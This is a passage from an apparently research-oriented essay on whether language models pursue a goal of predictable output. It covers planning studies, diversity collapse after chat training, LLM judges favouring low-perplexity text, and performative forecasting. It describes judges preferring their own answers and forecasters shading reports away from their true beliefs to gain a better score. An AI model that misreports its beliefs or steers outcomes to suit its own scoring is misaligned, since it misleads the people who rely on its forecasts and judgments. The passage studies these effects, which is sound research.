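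θ̃ ∈ argmin over θ of Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

In words, if every earlier position uses θ̃, then θ̃ is also the best choice for the present prediction. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such a point under certain conditions, including a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum. Large neural networks don't meet these conditions, so the proof suggests but doesn't guarantee the same result for them.

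The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best unrestricted one. A large gap means that good predictions need pre-caching, and a gap near zero means that breadcrumbs are enough.

### A task that requires pre-caching

To check that transformers can pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues invented a task that is very hard without it. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to predict

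yₙ = zₙ·[sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ)·xₙ

The answer is xₙ when the switch is off and a sum of ten sines, based on the previous ten numbers, when it is on. The networks had only two layers. A network can use the first layer to compute sin(10xₙ) as each number arrives, although the prediction at that position never needs it, and the second layer to add up ten stored values. If it computes the sines only once the switch is on, it has to compute all ten in the second layer, which is too much for a network of this size.

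With p = 0.01, the chance that a given sine isn't needed at any of the next ten positions is about 90% (0.99¹⁰). The network still learned to store the sine through ordinary training. The table gives the normalised prediction error, which is 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
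| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Wu and colleagues also fitted probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal state. In the ordinarily trained networks, the probes could recover the sine of the current number after the first layer, but not the sines of earlier numbers. After the second layer they could recover the earlier sines too, as we would expect if the network had stored each sine and collected them later.

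### How much pre-caching ordinary text needs

The gap was much smaller in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained models from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens, using the design of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The losses below are average surprisals in nats.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| No past context | 5.33 |

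The myopia gap is 0.12 nats. Past context lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats and the myopic model's by 1.93, about 94% as much. Breadcrumbs therefore account for most of the benefit of context in a model of this size.

Comparing the ordinary model with a locally myopic model shows how much pre-caching worsens the ordinary model's prediction of the next word. The locally myopic model has its own parameters for the current position but reads the past from a frozen copy of the ordinary model, so it benefits from pre-caching without doing any. Its loss was only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. This comparison is needed because a small myopia gap could also arise if pre-caching greatly harmed current predictions and helped later ones only slightly more.

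On longer texts from books, the ordinary model predicted slightly worse than the myopic one for the first few words and better after that. Giving up some early accuracy for later accuracy is the first mark of a goal described at the start. But both models were predicting the same fixed text, so neither could make it easier to predict. An experimenter who finds this pattern in a model's surprisal should therefore check whether the model's choices changed the text.

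Wu and colleagues also found that pre-caching increases with scale. They continued training Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with and without the off-diagonal terms, and the gap between the two versions grew with model size. Because the models were already fully pre-trained, the gap partly depends on how well each one adapted to myopic training in a fairly short run. The texts were again only 64 tokens long, which limits how far ahead any preparation could help.

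How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimates how strongly a model's computation before it starts writing is related to each token it later writes. The relation was strongest for the first few tokens and then faded in text generated from a formal grammar, but it stayed comparatively strong much further ahead in path-finding problems.

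### Heading for a rhyme

The best-known evidence that a model chooses words because of a later word comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model, completed the couplet about the carrot. They used a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

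The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", but with those features suppressed it could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) repeats this example. The intervention changed the middle of the line as well as its last word, because the model had been writing "like a starving" in preparation for "rabbit".

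They could also insert a new target, such as "green". Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reports that the inserted word appeared in the new line in 70% of the 25 poems they tried, and that in the example they tested position by position, inserting it had an effect only at the line break. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

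These interventions show that a later word can influence the words before it, but they don't show why the model chose "rabbit". The need for a rhyme seems enough to explain that choice. When the researchers inserted "green", the model wrote a line leading up to "green" even though that word didn't rhyme. The planning mechanism apparently works towards whatever target it is given, so it could serve a predictability goal if the model had one. Hubinger and colleagues have a similar worry, that training might put planning machinery to other uses.

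Ordinary prediction already rewards planning over short distances. In the discussion under *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gives the example of Claude answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call a person who studies the stars. Claude has to anticipate "astronomer" to choose "An". The informal GPT-3 trials with "tiger" and "orangutan" tested the same ability, but differences in prompt wording could have explained their results. Interventions inside the network avoid that problem because the prompt stays the same.

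### Where later studies disagree

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to write a context that suits it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires a representation of a later token to affect the tokens before it.

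Hanna and Ameisen found both effects over short distances in the Qwen-3 family. They gave the models openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Suppressing features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to choose "an", amplifying these features fivefold made "an" much more likely, while amplifying random features did not help.

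Some models could calculate that one dog was left, yet still wrote "there are 1 dog". They didn't use the later word to choose the verb. So even if researchers can find a later word in a model's internal state, they can't assume that it influenced the words before it.

The evidence from couplets is more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. To test whether the rest of the second line had adapted, Hanna and Ameisen removed its last word and measured how easily the model could still reach the new rhyme. Lines written during the intervention made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original lines did, so the models had a target rhyme but hardly adapted the earlier words to it.

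Maar and colleagues found more adaptation in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the rhyme by adding the average difference between two rhyme families to the model's internal state at the end of the first line. Given a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. It still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line already pointed to it. This was true of all the models, and lines written after the change pointed to the new rhyme about as well as normal lines pointed to the original one.

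The difference in method may explain some of this disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen were still pushing the model towards the new rhyme when it produced the last word, which could have hidden a small contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the only clue left was the second line.

Researchers have also had trouble finding the plan at the line break in other models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the rhyming word from the internal state there in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. When they replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, but the change had almost no effect on the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line, not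 from the state at the line break. They might still write towards the rhyme, since Maar and colleagues changed whole lines by intervening at the last word of the first line.

Jacopin found that inserting a new rhyme at the line break had no effect in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, as a July 2026 correction makes clear. Inserting it at the last token before the rhyming word did work, and in one example raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%. A model that chose its rhymes only at the last moment would show the same pattern.

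Ordinary prose shows even less sign of long-range planning. When Ma and Rui tested their probes on continuations of general text, the probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on how common each word was. This doesn't rule out a predictability goal, since a model could encode that the coming text will be easy to predict without encoding the exact words. After the opening of a licence agreement, for instance, it might encode that boilerplate will follow, but not which sentences.

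### Predictable text can look like planning

Text that is easy to predict can make a model seem to plan when it doesn't. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's output many steps ahead, but the model only has to add 2 each time.

This makes one recent result hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes a task in which two models generated random samples. Their internal states predicted nearby samples much better than distant ones, but the predictions improved as the models' own output filled the context, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen. The paper attributes this to models increasingly following a plan that they infer from their own output. But the predictions would also improve if the output had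 simply become more repetitive. Measuring the entropy of the output over the same stretch would help separate these explanations.

Real planning also makes text easier to predict. Maar and colleagues count a plan as successful only if the words before the target make it more likely. A line that begins "His hunger was like a starving" makes "rabbit" a good guess, and a human poet who had already chosen "rabbit" would prepare for it in much the same way. Lower surprisal at the end of a line is therefore a normal result of planning, and is not evidence about whether the model prefers predictable text. Anchor spans, phrases that recur across a chat model's answers, might be a larger example of the same effect.

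Chat models may plan more than base models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan, because a model that fails to predict "an" still sees it in the document before predicting "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes. Maar and colleagues found that planning scores were generally higher after instruction tuning, but they did not test which part of the training was responsible. Better planning would help a chat model pursue a predictability goal, but it would also help the model finish poems.

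### A test with the destination fixed

An experimenter can separate planning from a preference for predictable text by fixing how a text ends and varying only how predictable the words before the ending are. Suppose the model has to write a ship's log that ends with "and the ship came home". It can head the entry "Days" and count from one to twelve, or head it "Passengers" and list twelve surnames. Both versions have the same length and ending, but the days are much easier to predict. The experimenter measures the probability the model gives to each heading before it writes the rest.

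Both headings must be equally likely to lead to the ending. Suppose entries about days reached the ending 90% of the time and entries about passengers only 30%. Even if the model had no preference between the headings, 75% of the entries would be about days if the experimenter kept only those with the right ending. A good planner would also favour "Days", because that heading is more likely to lead to the target.

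The experimenter also needs to know how people choose when given the same instructions and ending. Many writers might prefer to count days, and an accurate model should match them. As with words A and B earlier, the test is most informative when people usually choose the harder heading, because a tilt towards predictable text then makes the easier heading more likely, while a low temperature makes it less likely. The table compares three models: one that matches human writers, one whose tilt doubles the odds of the easier heading, and one running at a temperature of 0.5.

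| People who choose the easier heading | Accurate model | Tilted model | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 84% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 16% |

A model might also choose "Days" because of a bias towards the word itself. To check this, the experimenter can begin with sample entries that list the days in random order and the passengers always in the same order, which makes the list under "Passengers" easier to predict. A model with a predictability goal should then switch to "Passengers". Both versions should use each heading equally often in the samples, so that heading frequency can't explain the switch.

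Finding no effect would mean little if the test were too small. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a study of rhyme planning in open models, reran one of its experiments after a reviewer asked whether it had enough statistical power. The rerun revealed a mechanism that the authors say they would otherwise have missed.

Researchers could also look for the preference inside the network. They could train a probe to estimate, from the model's internal state at the heading, how hard the rest of the entry will be to predict. Ma and Rui's results show that a successful probe would not prove that the model uses this information, so the researchers would then have to change the internal estimate without changing the text. If expected ease influences the choice, lowering the estimated difficulty of "Passengers" should make the model choose it more often. The change would have to leave the model's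 other expectations intact, especially how often writers use each heading and whether the entry will end with the ship coming home.

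## Chat models that write text they can easily predict

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) offers the strongest published suggestion that language models make their own text predictable for a purpose. It reports that chat models predict their own writing much better than base models predict theirs, and argues that completing a long answer requires a rough prediction of what will come later. Predictability would then be a means to a good answer, just as the words "like a starving" were a means of reaching "rabbit".

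### Phrases that recur across answers

Li and colleagues compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with chat models trained from them using human ratings. The chat models were worse at predicting other writers' text, including web pages, news stories and chat logs. Extra training on the same kinds of text did not close the gap.

On their own text, the chat models gave the top-ranked word an average probability of nearly 0.9. Base models averaged well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text. On human text, the chat models were slightly less certain than the base models, so their unusual confidence appears only when continuing their own writing.

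The researchers then took 80 short prompts, such as a request to compare Python and JavaScript, and sampled 100 answers to each. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens (roughly ten words) appeared in about 60% of a chat model's answers to a prompt. A quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, about a sentence.

Answers from chat models might share more phrases simply because their text is less varied, so Li and colleagues adjusted for diversity. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable words that together reach a set share of the probability. They set the share at 90% for chat models and 70% for base models, which made the base text less varied. With the largest Llama 2 models, 44% of four-token sequences in the chat text were unique, compared with 49% in the base text, down from 81% at a share of 90%. Almost twice as many answers from the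 chat model as from the base model still shared a ten-token sequence. The base model was also still less confident than the chat model, even on text from greedy decoding.

The adjustment is less convincing for confidence than for shared phrases. Suppose a base model gives "the" a probability of 0.65 and "a" 0.10. With a share of 70%, the software draws only from these two words and picks "the" 87% of the time, but the model's own probability for "the" is still 0.65. If Li and colleagues used the model's original probabilities, as seems likely, part of the remaining gap exists because the adjustment limits the software's choice of words without changing the model's confidence.

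Li and colleagues lined up the answers with software that biologists use to compare DNA, to see where the text matched. They looked for anchor spans, stretches of at least 30 characters that occur at the same place in at least 20% of the answers. In the chat model's answers about Python and JavaScript, several long spans appeared word for word in the same order, with more varied text in between. The base model's answers had no such structure. Li and colleagues compare the spans to an outline that the model fills in differently each time.

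### Why an agent might need to predict itself

Part of their argument concerns accumulating errors, which Cao and colleagues blamed for rising entropy. If each word has a small probability e of being a mistake, the probability of at least one mistake in n words is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 500, this is about 39%. (Their printed formula leaves out the inner subtraction.) Keeping to familiar phrases would reduce the risk.

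An agent gains nothing by planning if what happens next is random whatever it chooses. If it can choose exactly what happens next, it can do at least as well as in a world with the same possibilities and more randomness. A model that samples its own words creates some of the randomness it faces. Li and colleagues suggest that it therefore learns to avoid passages where it will be very uncertain and to move towards phrases it can reliably continue. They think this is probably unavoidable in a successful agent, so that a model that acts well must be worse at predicting arbitrary text.

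This would be a predictability goal of a limited kind, which the model would pursue only as far as it improves the answer.

However, an agent's need to predict its own later words doesn't explain why the same phrases recur in separate answers. The agent could pick one of eight outlines at random and then follow it closely. The choice would add only 3 bits of surprisal, and everything after it could be highly predictable, yet each outline's phrases would appear in only an eighth of the answers.

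Chat models choose between very few words at the start of an answer. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the "branching factor", which is the perplexity of a model's own text, or roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step. Chat training reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, but by as much as tenfold at the start of an answer, from about 12 to 1.2. Unless one outline is clearly the best, self-prediction gives a model little reason to narrow its choices so early.

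### How training could narrow the output by itself

Training for a high reward tends to reduce variety whatever the reward measures, as in the example of the two correct proofs. As *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, a system that only maximises reward can do so by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for straying from the starting model, as Zhao and colleagues did. The best probabilities then follow the tilt formula, with the reward r(y) of an answer y in place of entropy and λ as the strength of the penalty:

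π(y) ∝ p(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)

Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. With λ = 0.1, the better answer ends up with 88% of the probability. Lowering λ to 0.02 raises that to more than 99.99%, so a slight difference in quality can almost eliminate an acceptable alternative.

The ratings themselves may also favour predictable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters gave higher marks for helpfulness to the answer that a base model found more probable. The paper models the reward as

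r(y) = quality + b·log p(y)

and estimates b at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Typical answers may also be clearer, which would be a good reason to rate them higher, so b could include some real quality. Putting this reward into the previous formula gives

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + b/λ)·exp(quality/λ)

When several answers are equally good, training therefore sharpens the probabilities, and the most typical answer gains most.

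How much the more typical answer gains is uncertain, because b was estimated from the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Suppose two answers of 200 tokens differ in average surprisal by 0.2 nats per token. With b = 0.57 and λ = 0.1, the bias multiplies the odds of the more typical answer by about 3 if it depends on the average, but by about 10⁹⁹ if it depends on the total.

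Sharpening whole answers also produces behaviour that is hard to distinguish from a goal of writing predictable text. Cao and colleagues' correction showed that this sharpening favours words that leave few possible continuations. A model could therefore seem to steer towards predictable text several sentences ahead because raters liked typical answers.

Another cause is the developer's template, which normally surrounds a chat model's prompt and uses markers to separate the user's words from the model's reply. In *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025), five chat models answered the same prompts with and without their templates. The answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. Requests for random news led to headlines about sport, health and politics with a plain prompt, but mostly about science with the full template. Replacing the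 special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even plain labels for the speakers kept it down. Each model's parameters were the same throughout, so the narrowing depends at least partly on a cue that the model learned to associate with chat answers.

Yang and colleagues found that chat-style words can have a similar effect on a base model. Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, but whenever its top word had a low probability, a smaller chat model supplied one word instead. Most of these substitutions came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. They conclude that words such as "Sure" lead into predictable text that base models can already produce. However, the experiment inserts words exactly where the base model is most uncertain. It needs another control, in which a second base model supplies words at the same points, to show whether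 the chat style matters.

### Where the variety disappears

Developers of some open models release copies from each stage of training, so researchers can see when the models' answers become less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

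The Think and Instruct versions went through three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for outputs such as correct solutions. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

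| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version trained on examples from only two teacher models and lost most of its variety while imitating them. The Instruct version started from the Think model after that first stage, and further fine-tuning on examples from a wider range of sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Variety therefore seems to depend heavily on the training data.

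RL-Zero's 93% suggests that training a model to pursue a reward doesn't have to make its answers uniform. But that figure covers many tasks, such as story writing, that most of the RL-Zero training did not reward. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct version's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Some variety is also lost because the model makes fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the reduction in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming tasks.

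Other studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety, and no single stage always does. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples reduced the variety of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2's output more than preference optimisation did (42% against 21%), but the order reversed in the 13-billion version (15% against 26%). *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference optimisation destroyed it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied rather than too uniform, and that fine-tuning can correct either fault.

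*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced recurring stories about "Elias" and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the later training data of one open model. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) studied the favourite answers that chat models develop when they should answer at random. A base model from one family could predict the favourite in a separately trained family, which suggests that the task and the data determine it. If a model chose phrases to make its own later text predictable, there would be no particular reason for another family to settle on the same ones.

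### Newer models

Li and colleagues' main results come from Llama 2, which is now several generations old. Yang and colleagues found the same narrowing in Llama 3 and OLMo-2, and Karouzos and colleagues found it in Olmo 3. *Verbalized Sampling* (ICML 2026) tested closed models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Asking for several answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and newer ones may differ.

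The size of the gap depends on the task. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the chat version.

It is also less clear that newer models repeat the same words. Karouzos and colleagues found that variety of vocabulary in the Think model's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Newer chat models may often tell the same story in different words. A search for exact phrases would then miss much of what their answers have in common, although each answer might still be easy for the model to predict.

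In one comparison, asking a chat model for a set of answers with probabilities recovered 67% of the base model's variety. That a change of prompt can do this counts against a strong general preference for predictable text. But answers can vary while each remains predictable, so the experimenter should also measure how predictable each list of answers is to the model.

### Judges that favour low-perplexity text

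Developers often use language models to judge answers, and these judges may show a preference for predictable text more directly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's.

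Wataoka and colleagues suspected that models acting as judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They couldn't obtain word probabilities from GPT-4, so they tested six open models and later some Llama models. For each pair of answers, they calculated the difference in perplexity, based on the judge's surprisal at each answer. Most judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and several did so more strongly than people. This was generally true whether or not the judge had written either answer. Dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b were exceptions in at least some comparisons.

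The judges could therefore be rating their own answers higher because they find that text easy to predict. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that high-perplexity text often covers subjects that were rare in the judge's training data and that it has not fully learned. Low perplexity would then be a rough guide to quality, and a judge could use it without having predictable text as a goal.

Perplexity also explains only part of the judges' behaviour. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges compared correct and incorrect answers in different languages. Their preferences correlated with differences in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9–16% of the variation. The judges still preferred English to Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same. Better answers may also be easier to predict. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes work that uses tasks with checkable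 answers to separate quality from predictability. An experimenter could word correct answers unusually and wrong answers conventionally, then see which the judge prefers.

Even a judge that truly prefers low-perplexity answers may not be trying to influence the text it reads, because both answers already exist when it chooses. A test for a predictability goal must therefore make the judge's choice affect what it reads next. In one version, the judge has to continue the answer it prefers, and in the other, the answer it rejects. Example rounds show which rule applies. A judge that uses familiarity as a guide to quality should give the same verdicts in both versions, while one with a predictability goal should favour the more predictable answer in the first version and the less predictable one in the second.

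Karouzos and colleagues note that the Instruct version's preference data included pairs that a GPT model had judged. If such judges reward low perplexity, the next model will learn to write more predictable text, for much the same reason it would if human raters preferred such text.

### Removing an anchor span

An experimenter can remove an anchor span and see whether the model restores it. Suppose most of the model's answers about programming languages contain the sentence "Python is an interpreted language, which makes it easy to test small changes". The experimenter should replace that sentence with a paraphrase and let the model continue. If the model later writes the original sentence anyway, it has a habit of using that wording, since the paraphrase already gives the information. Deleting the sentence without replacing it would prove little, because the answer would then lack useful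 information and a good writer might put it back.

Forbidding the wording is more informative, as it was with loops. A model whose goal is predictable text should switch to another phrase that makes the rest of the answer easy to predict. The experimenter has to compare the surprisal of the text that follows each possible replacement, because a new phrase might be common without making the text after it easier to predict.

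In the closest published experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own words. This happened in both base and chat models, so a return to predictable text after a disturbance is not a sign that chat training gave the model a goal. Cao and colleagues found rising entropy in base models, but Yang and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, excluded the rarest words. Random tokens also damage the meaning of a text, whereas paraphrasing one phrase would leave the task intact.

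### Making the predictable route score worse

If predictability is only a means to a good answer, a model should abandon it when it leads to a worse one. Chat models often fail to do this when asked to sample from a probability distribution, even one they can describe correctly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Such a model might state that a fair die shows each number equally often, yet choose the same number nearly every time someone asks for a roll. Its predictability makes it worse at the task, which is hard to explain if the purpose of predictability is to improve answers. A habit from training is a more natural explanation, although the model might also be unable to randomise.

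A better test would use choices that the model can certainly carry out. Suppose it has to fill a page with either the twelve months or twelve invented surnames, and the instructions give a score for each. The months are easier to predict. If s is the score and H the entropy of the page, we can estimate the model's preference from

log [π(months)/π(names)] = h + k·(s_months − s_names) + g·(H_names − H_months)

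Here h is any fixed liking for months, k is the weight on the score, and g is the weight on predictability. To separate h from g, the experimenter can make the surnames the easier list, as with the passengers in the ship's log. If the surnames instead carry 36 more bits of entropy than the months, with k = 0.5 and g = 0.05, the model would give up as many as 3.6 points for the easier page before the effects of score and predictability cancelled out.

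A positive g could still arise because the model is sensibly avoiding mistakes on the harder page. The experimenter can check this by scoring only the heading, so that errors further down don't affect the score. A model that uses predictability as a means of avoiding mistakes should then have a g close to zero. The table compares four explanations on these tests.

| Explanation | Wording of the span forbidden | Predictable page scores less | Only the heading scores |
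|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of using certain phrases | Next most probable wording | Keeps its usual choice | Keeps its usual choice |
| Aim of answering well | Same information in other words | Switches | Takes the higher score |
| Predictability as a means | Another phrase that makes the rest easier to control | Switches once the loss exceeds the benefit | Takes the higher score |
| Predictability for its own sake | Another phrase that leads to easy text | Gives up some points for easier text | Still gives up some points |

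The experimenter must change the scores in the prompt, not through further training, because training could remove either a habit or a goal. The experimenter also has to check that the model can apply the scores, perhaps by testing whether it chooses correctly between equally predictable pages. Otherwise, a small k could mean only that the model didn't follow the instructions.

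## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A model writing a page controls every word on it. A forecaster has much less control over events, but people act on its forecasts. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a forecast's influence can make it wrong or make it come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the effect as common, arising whenever a model makes predictions about people. That is slightly too strong, since a forecast has no influence if nobody reads it, and one of the proposed remedies relies on this exception.

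### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), published on the forum LessWrong, is about a machine that learns to forecast almost anything. Its characters debate whether the machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies. One of them, an engineer, argues that the machine's answer isn't really separate from the observation it predicts, so the probability of the observation given the answer has to be one.

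John Maxwell (2019) disagreed in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*. He argued that a machine can't take its answer as given while it is still working it out. Its picture of the world might include a box that makes forecasts, but it would have no special reason to connect that box with its own reasoning. People similarly have to study their own brains from the outside, like anything else.

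One commenter replied that training favours simple models, and that a model that has to predict its own behaviour could reuse its existing forecasting machinery. This would be simpler than storing a second description of that machinery, and the commenter argued that it would produce a self-model. Maxwell answered that training data is seldom about the model, and that a model can predict a system well without recognising that system as itself.

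Another commenter thought that whether the machine looks for fixed points, which are forecasts that are still accurate after people have acted on them, depends on how it was trained. If training scores forecasts against events that those forecasts influenced, it will favour any model that finds fixed points. If the machine learns only from data it can't affect, and its parameters never change afterwards, it probably won't look for them. This agrees with the argument that pre-training on fixed documents does not reward a predictability goal.

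In a follow-up post, Maxwell described cases that need no self-model. Suppose the machine has learned only that some forecasting system has an excellent record. The machine's forecast for next year includes an announcement by that system and the public's reaction to it. If the announcement doesn't match the later events, the forecast is implausible given the system's record, so the machine revises the forecast until they match. The result is a fixed point, whether or not that system is the machine itself.

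A forecaster can also reach a fixed point without searching for one. In Demski's example, someone asks the machine what they will do and tends to follow its answer. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next answer reinforces it.

A simple model from the same discussion shows how this can happen with no knowledge of influence at all. On each round the machine announces either A or B. If it announces A, then A happens 99% of the time, and if it announces B, then B always happens. The machine assumes that its announcements have no effect, and announces B as often as B has happened so far. If that share is r, the probability of B on the next round is

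r + 0.01·(1 − r)

which is larger than r until r reaches 1. The machine therefore drifts towards always announcing B. Because B is also the more predictable outcome, the drift looks like a preference for predictability, although nothing in the machine compares the two outcomes.

Searching for the single most probable story can mislead a forecaster in the same way that it makes generated text monotonous. If a political crisis could unfold in hundreds of ways and a quiet year in only one, the quiet year may be more probable than any single version of the crisis, even if a crisis of some kind is much more likely. If people act on that forecast, the way the software picks a story may lead them to bring about the more predictable outcome.

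### Why an honest scoring rule stops working

Forecasters often receive a score based on the probabilities they announced and what then happened. A scoring rule is strictly proper if announcing one's true beliefs is the only way to get the best expected score. The logarithmic rule (minus the surprisal) and squared error are both strictly proper. Language models are trained with the logarithmic rule.

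Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for an event whose actual probability is q. Its expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If q is fixed, the best forecast is p = q. But if announcing the forecast influences the event, q becomes a function f(p), and the forecaster can also lower its expected error by making the event more predictable.

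At a fixed point, where f(p) = p, a small inaccuracy costs very little because the first term is a square. The change in the second term is proportional to the inaccuracy. The slope of the total error there is

f′(p)·(1 − 2p)

where f′(p) is the strength of the influence. The slope is zero only if the influence is zero or p is exactly one half. Otherwise, the forecaster can do better by shading its report, which means announcing something slightly different from the truth.

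For example, let f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2·(p − 0.7), so that each extra percentage point in the announcement raises the actual probability by a fifth of a point. The only fixed point is 70%, where the expected error is 0.21. Announcing 76.7% makes the event 71.3% likely and lowers the expected error to about 0.207. The forecaster makes this small gain by announcing a probability that is more than five points too high.

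Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that switching to another strictly proper rule does not remove the problem. For any such rule and any fixed point short of certainty, they can construct an influence that makes a dishonest report score better, even though it is weak enough to leave only one fixed point. They also show that if we draw a smooth influence function at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the score-maximising report is a fixed point short of certainty is zero.

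To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, scored by squared error. They generated 1,000 random linear influence functions and found the score-maximising report for each. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948.

| | Average | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from report to actual probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
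| Distance from report to fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are Euclidean distances between lists of five probabilities. A forecaster who overstated one outcome by about 9 percentage points and understated the other four by just over 2 points each would have an error of 0.1. Errors tended to be larger when the influence was stronger (correlation 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability (0.41). Random linear functions don't model how any real public reacts, so the figures show only that large errors don't require unusual circumstances.

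### A bank run with two stable forecasts

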